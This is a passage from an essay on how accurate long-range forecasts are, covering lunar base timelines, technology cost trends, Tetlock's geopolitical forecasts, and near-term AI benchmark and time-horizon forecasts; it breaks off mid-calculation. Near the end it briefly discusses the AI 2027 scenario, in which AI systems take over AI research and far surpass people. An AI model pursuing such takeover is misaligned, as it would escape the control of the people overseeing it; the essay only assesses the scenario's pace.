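Plans for the base are less settled. NASA's *Moon Base User’s Guide* (2026) divides the work into three phases that would deliver about 4, 60 and 150 tonnes of cargo. The total of 214 tonnes is close to the 222 tonnes the Army planned to land by November 1966, but NASA allows about eleven years, while the Army allowed 22 months. The first phase runs through 2028, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), so less than 2% of the cargo would arrive before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Later presidents and Congresses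 would have to pay for nearly all the rest.

A lunar base may cost more than the roughly $30 billion NASA now expects. When NASA announced the plan, it also said that the International Space Station, which is much closer to Earth, had cost more than $100 billion and taken two decades. Reusable rockets have made launches far cheaper since the station was built, but the plan includes 73 landings, and only about half of this century's uncrewed attempts to land on the Moon have succeeded.

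Contracts signed so far commit the government to only a small part of this. In November NASA chose eight companies that can compete for cargo deliveries worth up to $10 billion over ten years, but a future administration could order far less. NASA has already dropped expensive Artemis projects, including a space station that was to orbit the Moon. By June 2026, contracts for hardware that NASA had cancelled came to $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*).

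There are still reasons to take this plan more seriously than its predecessors. Artemis has continued through two changes of president, while the Space Exploration Initiative and Constellation each ended after one. It has also flown a crew around the Moon, which neither of them came close to doing. The United States now has a rival again in China. It funded a Moon landing because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, which then faded, but a Chinese station that operates for decades could be a more lasting reason to spend. Even so, the 2036 date is best read as conditional, because it depends on about ten annual budgets that Congress has not yet passed.

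Scoring that date requires deciding what counts as a base. Isaacman has said that the "first elements" will be waiting when astronauts return, so NASA could say in 2028 that it has a base. NASA's goal for the third phase, a continuous crew, is much closer to the permanent base that RAND's panel had in mind.

China and Russia plan to open their lunar station in 2035, but they designed it to run for long periods without people, so it could open on time without being permanently occupied. China's record on a comparable project is good. In 2010 it planned to complete a space station in Earth orbit in about 2020, and it finished in 2022, with no election in between that might have brought in a government that cancelled the work. But one station is weak evidence that a lunar programme will keep to its schedule, and outsiders learn much less about disputes over money in Beijing than in Washington.

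## How error grows with the forecast horizon

The costs of many manufactured products have followed steady trends that a forecaster could extend, which spending on lunar bases has never done. This makes forecasts of those costs much easier to study. A researcher can pick any year in a long cost record, forecast later costs from the earlier data alone, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, called hindcasting, produces thousands of forecasts by a single rule, so the researcher can compare short-range forecasts with long-range ones.

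Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and Japanese beer.

### A steady trend with random shocks

In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + random shock

On a logarithmic scale, a cost that falls by a steady percentage drops by the same amount each year, and this amount is the drift. The shocks average zero, and K is their standard deviation, or typical size. Each shock has a permanent effect, so after a bad year the cost returns to its usual rate of decline but from a higher level.

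To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, and then extend it. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** Independent shocks partly cancel out, so their expected squared sum grows only in proportion to their number. After τ years it is K²τ.
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** An average of m yearly changes has an expected squared error of K²/m. The forecast repeats this mistake every year for τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and the squared error by τ². This gives K²τ²/m.

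The past shocks that distort the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two amounts add up:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With 20 years of data, future shocks and error in the drift estimate contribute equally to the forecast error at a horizon of 20 years. Future shocks dominate at much shorter horizons, where a forecast four times as distant has only about twice the typical error. At much longer horizons, error in the drift estimate dominates, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as disagreement among RAND's experts did.

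Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by moving through each record year by year and forecasting from only the latest six years of costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way. With this link between shocks added, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the link to fit those same errors, so the match in size is little evidence for the model, but the match in how the errors grew across 20 horizons is better evidence.

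The choice of technologies probably makes the results look too good. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including American nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which to drop. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. There was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few records were long enough to test this.

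### Moore's law and Wright's law

People often call any steady percentage fall in cost over time Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed an older rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on production rather than time, and falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

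Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A model that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecast's likely error depends more on the technology than on the law used.

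The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost falls at a rate g and total production grows at a rate h:

cost = a × e^(−gt)
total production = b × e^(ht)

Removing time t from these equations leaves cost proportional to (total production)^(−g/h), which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues credit this argument to Devendra Sahal and found that it fitted their data closely. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when a forecast from one law was far off, the forecast from the other was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

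Wright's narrow lead may not help much in predicting dates, because the test used actual production figures and a forecaster would have to predict production too. The laws would give clearly different dates if production stopped growing or suddenly sped up, but the data contain few such cases.

### From an error in cost to an error in years

These studies measure how far off a cost forecast is in a given year. To find how many years early or late a given cost arrives, one divides by the speed of the trend:

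error in date ≈ error in log cost ÷ yearly fall in log cost

Farmer and Lafond's data include one of the fastest trends, the cost of a transistor, and one of the slowest, the cost of primary aluminium. Log cost fell by 0.50 a year for transistors, with K = 0.24, and by 0.02 a year for aluminium, with K = 0.08. With 20 years of data, the formula gives these typical errors:

| | Yearly fall in cost | Forecast horizon | Error in cost | Error in date |
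|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 5 years | Factor of 1.8 | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 20 years | Factor of 4.6 | 3 years |
| Aluminium | 2% | 5 years | Factor of 1.2 | 10 years |
| Aluminium | 2% | 20 years | Factor of 1.7 | 25 years |

Allowing for linked shocks would make all of these errors about a third larger.

The cost of a transistor is harder to predict than the cost of aluminium, but the date when it reaches a given level is easier to predict. On trend, transistors become about 22,000 times cheaper over 20 years, so a cost forecast that is off by a factor of 4.6 is off by only three years of progress. Aluminium becomes only about a third cheaper, so even a small error in price can equal decades of progress. After 20 years of data, the estimated decline in aluminium's cost would be 2% a year, give or take 1.8 percentage points, so a forecaster could barely tell that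 it was getting cheaper, and any predicted date would be close to meaningless.

This is one reason why dates for computing may hold up better than others. Albright's judges had rated forecasts about computers and communication far above the rest. But transistors and aluminium exaggerate the difference. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, on average:

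K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76g

The error in date depends on K/g, which on this line is about 0.8 at the transistor's rate of progress and 1.8 at aluminium's. Dates for a very fast technology are usually about twice as accurate as those for a very slow one, although the table shows a roughly eightfold gap. By this measure, memory chips did no better than PVC, a plastic whose cost fell by about 7% a year with small shocks. Computing has a much clearer advantage over products with no downward trend. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, so extrapolation cannot predict when coal will become cheap.

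Solar panel prices show how far off a forecast date can be even when the trend continues. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about $0.10 per watt, which was about ten years ahead of the trend but still within the model's 95% range.

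For transistors, the formula also predicts that error as a share of the forecast horizon falls from 24% at five years to 15% at twenty. Fye and colleagues found the opposite in their collection of published forecasts, where far fewer of those looking more than ten years ahead had errors within 30% of the horizon. Random shocks around a stable trend therefore can't explain why distant forecasts did so badly.

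Nagy and colleagues' results are closer to Fye's. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030. At the rate of decline they forecast, costs would take about 6 years to fall by a factor of two and 15 years to fall by a factor of five, so the expected errors equal a little under 60% of the horizon for 2020 and about 70% for 2030.

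### Changed trends and unknown targets

Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes that the drift never changes. It sometimes did change for the technologies in their test, so the measured errors include some of the effect, but anyone who relies on a single trend may pick one that changes. The cost of building coal power plants fell until about 1980 and then rose. Processor clock speeds grew exponentially for decades and then nearly stopped rising around 2005, because faster chips produced too much heat.

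The adoption of a technology is even less regular than its cost. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, which implied that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the 2027 date will be far too early. Solar's share of electricity has recently doubled about every three years, so the agency's date will probably be about twenty years too late. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for this extrapolation.

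Not knowing how much progress a task requires can matter more than either shocks or changes in the trend. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 thinks that a machine will be able to translate well once transistors are a million times cheaper, but could be wrong about this by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. At the transistor's rate of progress:

- a million times cheaper takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.50 ≈ 28 years
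- an error of a factor of 1,000 adds or removes ln(1,000) ÷ 0.50 ≈ 14 years

Even if the forecaster predicts the cost of transistors perfectly, the possible dates run from 14 to 41 years ahead. The random shocks would add an error of only three or four years over a similar period. A fast trend still reduces the error in years. At aluminium's slower rate, an error of a factor of 1,000 would equal about 345 years.

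Machine translation forecasters were in roughly this position, since nobody knew how much computing the task needed. Trends in AI benchmark scores track the ability more directly, though someone still has to decide which score is high enough.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Many events can't be forecast from a cost curve, so forecasters have to judge their probability. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is the longest-range study to score such judgments. It scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997.

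Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that it had nuclear weapons. A declaration counted only with a verified test explosion. In 1997 the forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The nuclear questions are somewhat like the lunar base, because other countries had already built the weapon and the main uncertainty was whether another government would decide to build it.

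The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. "Specialists" had worked on the subject in question. The last two columns give scores for two simple rules, for comparison. One rule gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, and the other gives every event a probability of zero.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Specialists | Others | Same probability for all | Zero for all |
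|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The forecasters beat both rules at 10 and 25 years, on both subjects. This is impressive because the first rule uses the true share of events, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. When a country did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, the specialists had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, and the others 52%.

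Scores got worse with the horizon, but so did the scores of the simple rules. Over a longer period more events happen, which makes a forecast of "no change" riskier. A fairer measure is how much of the first rule's error the forecasters removed:

share removed = 1 − forecasters' score ÷ rule's score

For nuclear specialists this fell from about 67% at 10 years to 50% at 25, and for the others from about 33% to 20%. For borders it fell from about 36% to 12%. These figures are rough because the scores are rounded, but skill declined in every group between 10 and 25 years without disappearing. The five-year nuclear figures are not very informative, because only one of the 42 forecast events had happened by then.

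In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006, nine years after the forecast. Tetlock and colleagues chose this example because it was right, but they think most of the specialists reasoned similarly.

Only these three countries changed status during the study, so the nuclear result depends on very few events. Many of the other questions were easy, such as those about Sweden and Brazil, which had given up their weapons programmes. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period. When they recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired the bomb, the specialists kept their lead.

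The forecasters also worked quickly, at about a minute per country, and had trouble working out how risk adds up over time. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is:

1 − (1 − f)⁵

If the risk of an event is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes a 41% chance over 25. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in five years gave lower figures for longer periods than this formula implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to it. A person can think clearly about the next few years and still be wrong about the next few decades because of poor arithmetic.

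Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolated the decline in accuracy beyond 25 years. On their curve, forecasts about borders become no better than always answering 50% just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still better than that at 100 years. That is a long way to extrapolate from three horizons. Always answering 50% is also very easy to beat when events are rare. On the 25-year nuclear questions, even always answering zero would have scored 0.12, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% (lower is better).

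### Why distant forecasts can score better

Public forecasting websites have far more forecasts than Tetlock's study, but over much shorter horizons. A blogger, niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook in three ways. In this table, a positive correlation means that more distant forecasts had worse scores:

| What is compared | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
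|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Average scores of different questions | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Forecasts on the same question | Distant ones worse | Distant ones worse |

Only the last row clearly shows people becoming more accurate as an event gets closer, as one would expect. The correlations in the first two rows are tiny, and on PredictionBook they have the opposite sign from the one expected.

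An invented example shows how these results can all be true. One question asks whether world population will pass a certain figure in ten years, and another asks who will win a close election in one year. Both events happen, and forecasters give them these probabilities:

| | Ten years before | One year before | One week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 90% (score 0.01) | 99% (score 0.0001) | – |
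| Election | – | 50% (score 0.25) | 70% (score 0.09) |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.09 |

On each question, the later forecast is better. But the ten-year forecasts look best by far on average, because the only question asked ten years ahead was an easy one. This is Simpson's paradox, and niplav suspects it affected the PredictionBook results.

Open Philanthropy staff attach probabilities to the results they expect from grants, such as an 80% chance that they will want to renew one. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined 743 of these forecasts that staff had already scored. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and accuracy had no clear relationship with the forecast horizon. Prieto suggests this may be because staff avoid long-range questions that look too hard. Time may also be the wrong measure of difficulty.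 If a research project is delayed by two years, the forecast horizon gets longer, but the findings don't become harder to predict.

Differences in who chooses the questions provide some evidence for this explanation. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose organisers chose the questions, but rose on PredictionBook, where users choose what to forecast. Metaculus is in between, both in how questions are chosen and in how accuracy changes with the horizon. Open Philanthropy calls this explanation a working hypothesis, which is fair, since three sites that differ in many other ways can't settle it.

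Open Philanthropy's data have other weaknesses. Forecasters usually scored their own forecasts, and another 487 forecasts were overdue but unscored. Only 13% of all the forecasts looked four or more years ahead, so the lack of a relationship between error and horizon mostly applies to forecasts one to three years ahead.

The websites' data don't reach much further. The median forecast in niplav's data was made about four months ahead, and the longest just over ten years ahead. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts that were made five years before the answer was known and could be scored. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* points out that people who forecast as a hobby or for money usually want quick results, so they have little reason to answer questions about 2050.

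Long-range data is so scarce that estimates of how far ahead people can forecast depend almost entirely on which curve one fits to the data. Niplav tried to find the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guessing. For PredictionBook, one reasonable-looking curve gave 18 years and another gave less than a day.

### One question followed over time

Following a single question over time removes the problem of unequal difficulty. The websites do this by recording how forecasts for one deadline change as it approaches, whereas Tetlock and colleagues asked people on one day about three different deadlines.

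Scores on a single question should improve even if the early forecasts were as good as possible. For someone with perfect calibration, the expected Brier score of a forecast with probability p is:

p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster is well calibrated, their expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.16 for 80% and about 0.05 for 95%. As evidence arrives, a good forecaster moves towards 0% or 100%, and the expected score falls. A worse score ten years ahead may therefore mean only that the forecaster knew less at the time and gave a less certain forecast.

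Rethink Priorities did, however, find a real fault on both websites. Forecasters consistently overestimated the probability that the events they were asked about would happen, and this bias seemed to grow with the time left until the answer was known. The RAND panels made a similar mistake, setting both their 50% and 90% dates too early. The websites' data may understate the bias, because wrong predictions that an event will happen are usually the last to be recorded.

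## Near-term AI forecasts checked against results

Most people who have made short-range forecasts about AI since 2021 have expected too little to happen, although users of public forecasting websites tend to expect too many events.

Many of these forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems. Anyone can look up the scores, so there is less room to argue over wording than with older forecasts. But a high score is weaker evidence that a system is useful outside the test.

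### Mathematics tests from 2021 to 2025

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to forecast AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, a year ahead. MATH contains competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and others, the contestants expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the contestants did. But both results for July 2023 fell near the middle of the ranges he had forecast in mid-2022.

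The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Eighty were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

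By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
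| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models caused all four results, so the four failures are not independent. The experts' column may also represent few people. According to Hadshar's figures, only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about more advanced AI.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts expected the Olympiad gold in 2030. The superforecasters' median date was 2035. The gold came less than three years after the tournament closed, about a third of the wait the experts expected and a fifth of the wait the superforecasters expected. Amara's law implies that forecasts this near-term should be too optimistic, but both groups' forecasts were too pessimistic.

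The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about climate technology but less accurate about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

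Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

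Some forecasters may also not have known how much AI training already cost. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the model had cost more than $100 million.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters did better in a survey that the website AI Digest opened in late 2024, with questions about the end of 2025. It drew 421 people, mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and another partner. The last column of this table divides the gain that the median forecaster expected by the gain that occurred, so 100% is a perfect forecast:

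| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

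The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open. Before o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%.

The median forecasts were very accurate on two benchmarks and fairly accurate on two more. On Cybench, some forecasters cited the difficulty of the problems but did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

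The same people did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

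Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is:

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

This is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are very few.

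A group's median forecast can also be accurate when its individual forecasters are badly overconfident. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. When the answer was a quantity, they had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain it. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) found overconfidence on every question without waiting for the results. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them, far short of 90%. Some ranges were too high and others too low, so the median could still be accurate.

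### METR's task time horizons

RE-Bench is the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR also publishes a trend that many AI forecasters extend. It measures a model's task time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

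chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task time horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. METR also publishes a shorter task time horizon, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

In March 2025 the best public model had a task time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their estimate of the doubling time is much shorter than the one METR published in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) give estimates from the months between:

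| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, for 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025, for that year so far | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, so the last two rows don't show that progress slowed. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (early 2026) predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

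The doubling time of the task time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Professionals had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January set, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for such uncertainties and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as two people's times usually differ, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

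Equal multiples also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in that easier range may have required little new ability.

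Work inside AI companies is also messier than METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own research tasks without help:

| Human work needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the curve above to the October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, gives a task time horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the horizon is about 16 minutes, the same as the adjusted figure in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compares that figure with an extrapolation of METR's trend at 80% success, which is 33 times as long.

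The choice of success rate also changes how fast the models seem to be improving. In March the same calculation gives 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure doubled about every five months, while the 80% figure hardly moved. These estimates are rough because they rest on only four percentages, but they fit Naam's argument that the models' ability to do work very reliably is improving much more slowly than the forecasts implied, even though progress at 50% success is rapid. Results also vary greatly by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models.

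METR warns against treating the hours in its measure as hours of ordinary work, because it times people who are new to each task. Employees know their own projects and work faster. A forecast can therefore be right about METR's measure but badly wrong if the same number of hours is applied to office work.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters every month. Many of its forecasts can't be checked yet, such as the forecast that AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. But the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. When whole groups revise their forecasts in one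 direction, as with the slipping dates in the speech surveys, the earlier forecasts were probably biased. In this case, they probably predicted too little change.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these results:

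| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
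| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment so far | Most: little | Little |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both of the benchmarks he missed badly. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. AI researchers surveyed in 2024 had expected this around the middle of the century. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems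 that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The 2022 tournament partly supports this, since its superforecasters also gave the AI results less than half the probability that experts did. But across all subjects in the tournament, superforecasters scored as well as the experts. Todd's list is also weighted towards benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly, and a list with more questions about jobs and economic growth would favour cautious forecasters. The ranking is evidence only about who forecast fast-moving AI measures well over about 18 months, when expecting more progress was nearly always right.

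The verdict on company leaders is the weakest part. Todd's rule of thumb is that events they predicted within six months took six to eighteen months, and eighteen months would be a relative error of 200%. Leaders also choose what to predict, unlike a panel, which has to answer the questions it is given. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether that happened on time depends on whether one counts only Anthropic's code or all code.

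Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are an exception to the pattern. In January, the best model's task time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she forecast a median of 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. Weeks later, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

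So far Cotra's January forecast looks better than her revised one. At the current doubling time, the 27 hours that METR measured in November would grow to about 35 by the end of December, which is within her January range and far below her revised figure. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks and tested only public models, and Cotra had doubted that METR could measure such long tasks at all. But the estimate that prompted her revision was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

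### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI systems could take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. Many readers thought this timeline was far too fast. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecast.

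The pace converts into a delay as follows:

actual time = predicted time ÷ pace

An event that the scenario placed a year after publication would take 13 to 17 months. If the pace stayed the same, events it placed in December 2027 would come between spring 2028 and early 2029. The authors had presented the scenario as the course they thought most likely, and their median was later, so a delay of this size is not evidence that their median was too early.

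A single overall pace for the scenario hides large differences between its parts. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic had about $65 billion. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI's acceleration of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that tasks in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google, although the scenario's authors had warned that benchmark tasks might differ greatly from real ones. Whether the scenario has been too fast or too slow so far depends on how much weight each of these comparisons gets.

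### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd explains many of his misses by a compromise between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new. Suppose a forecaster has to choose between doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months, and looks 18 months ahead:

- the slow trend gives growth of 2^(18/7) ≈ 6 times
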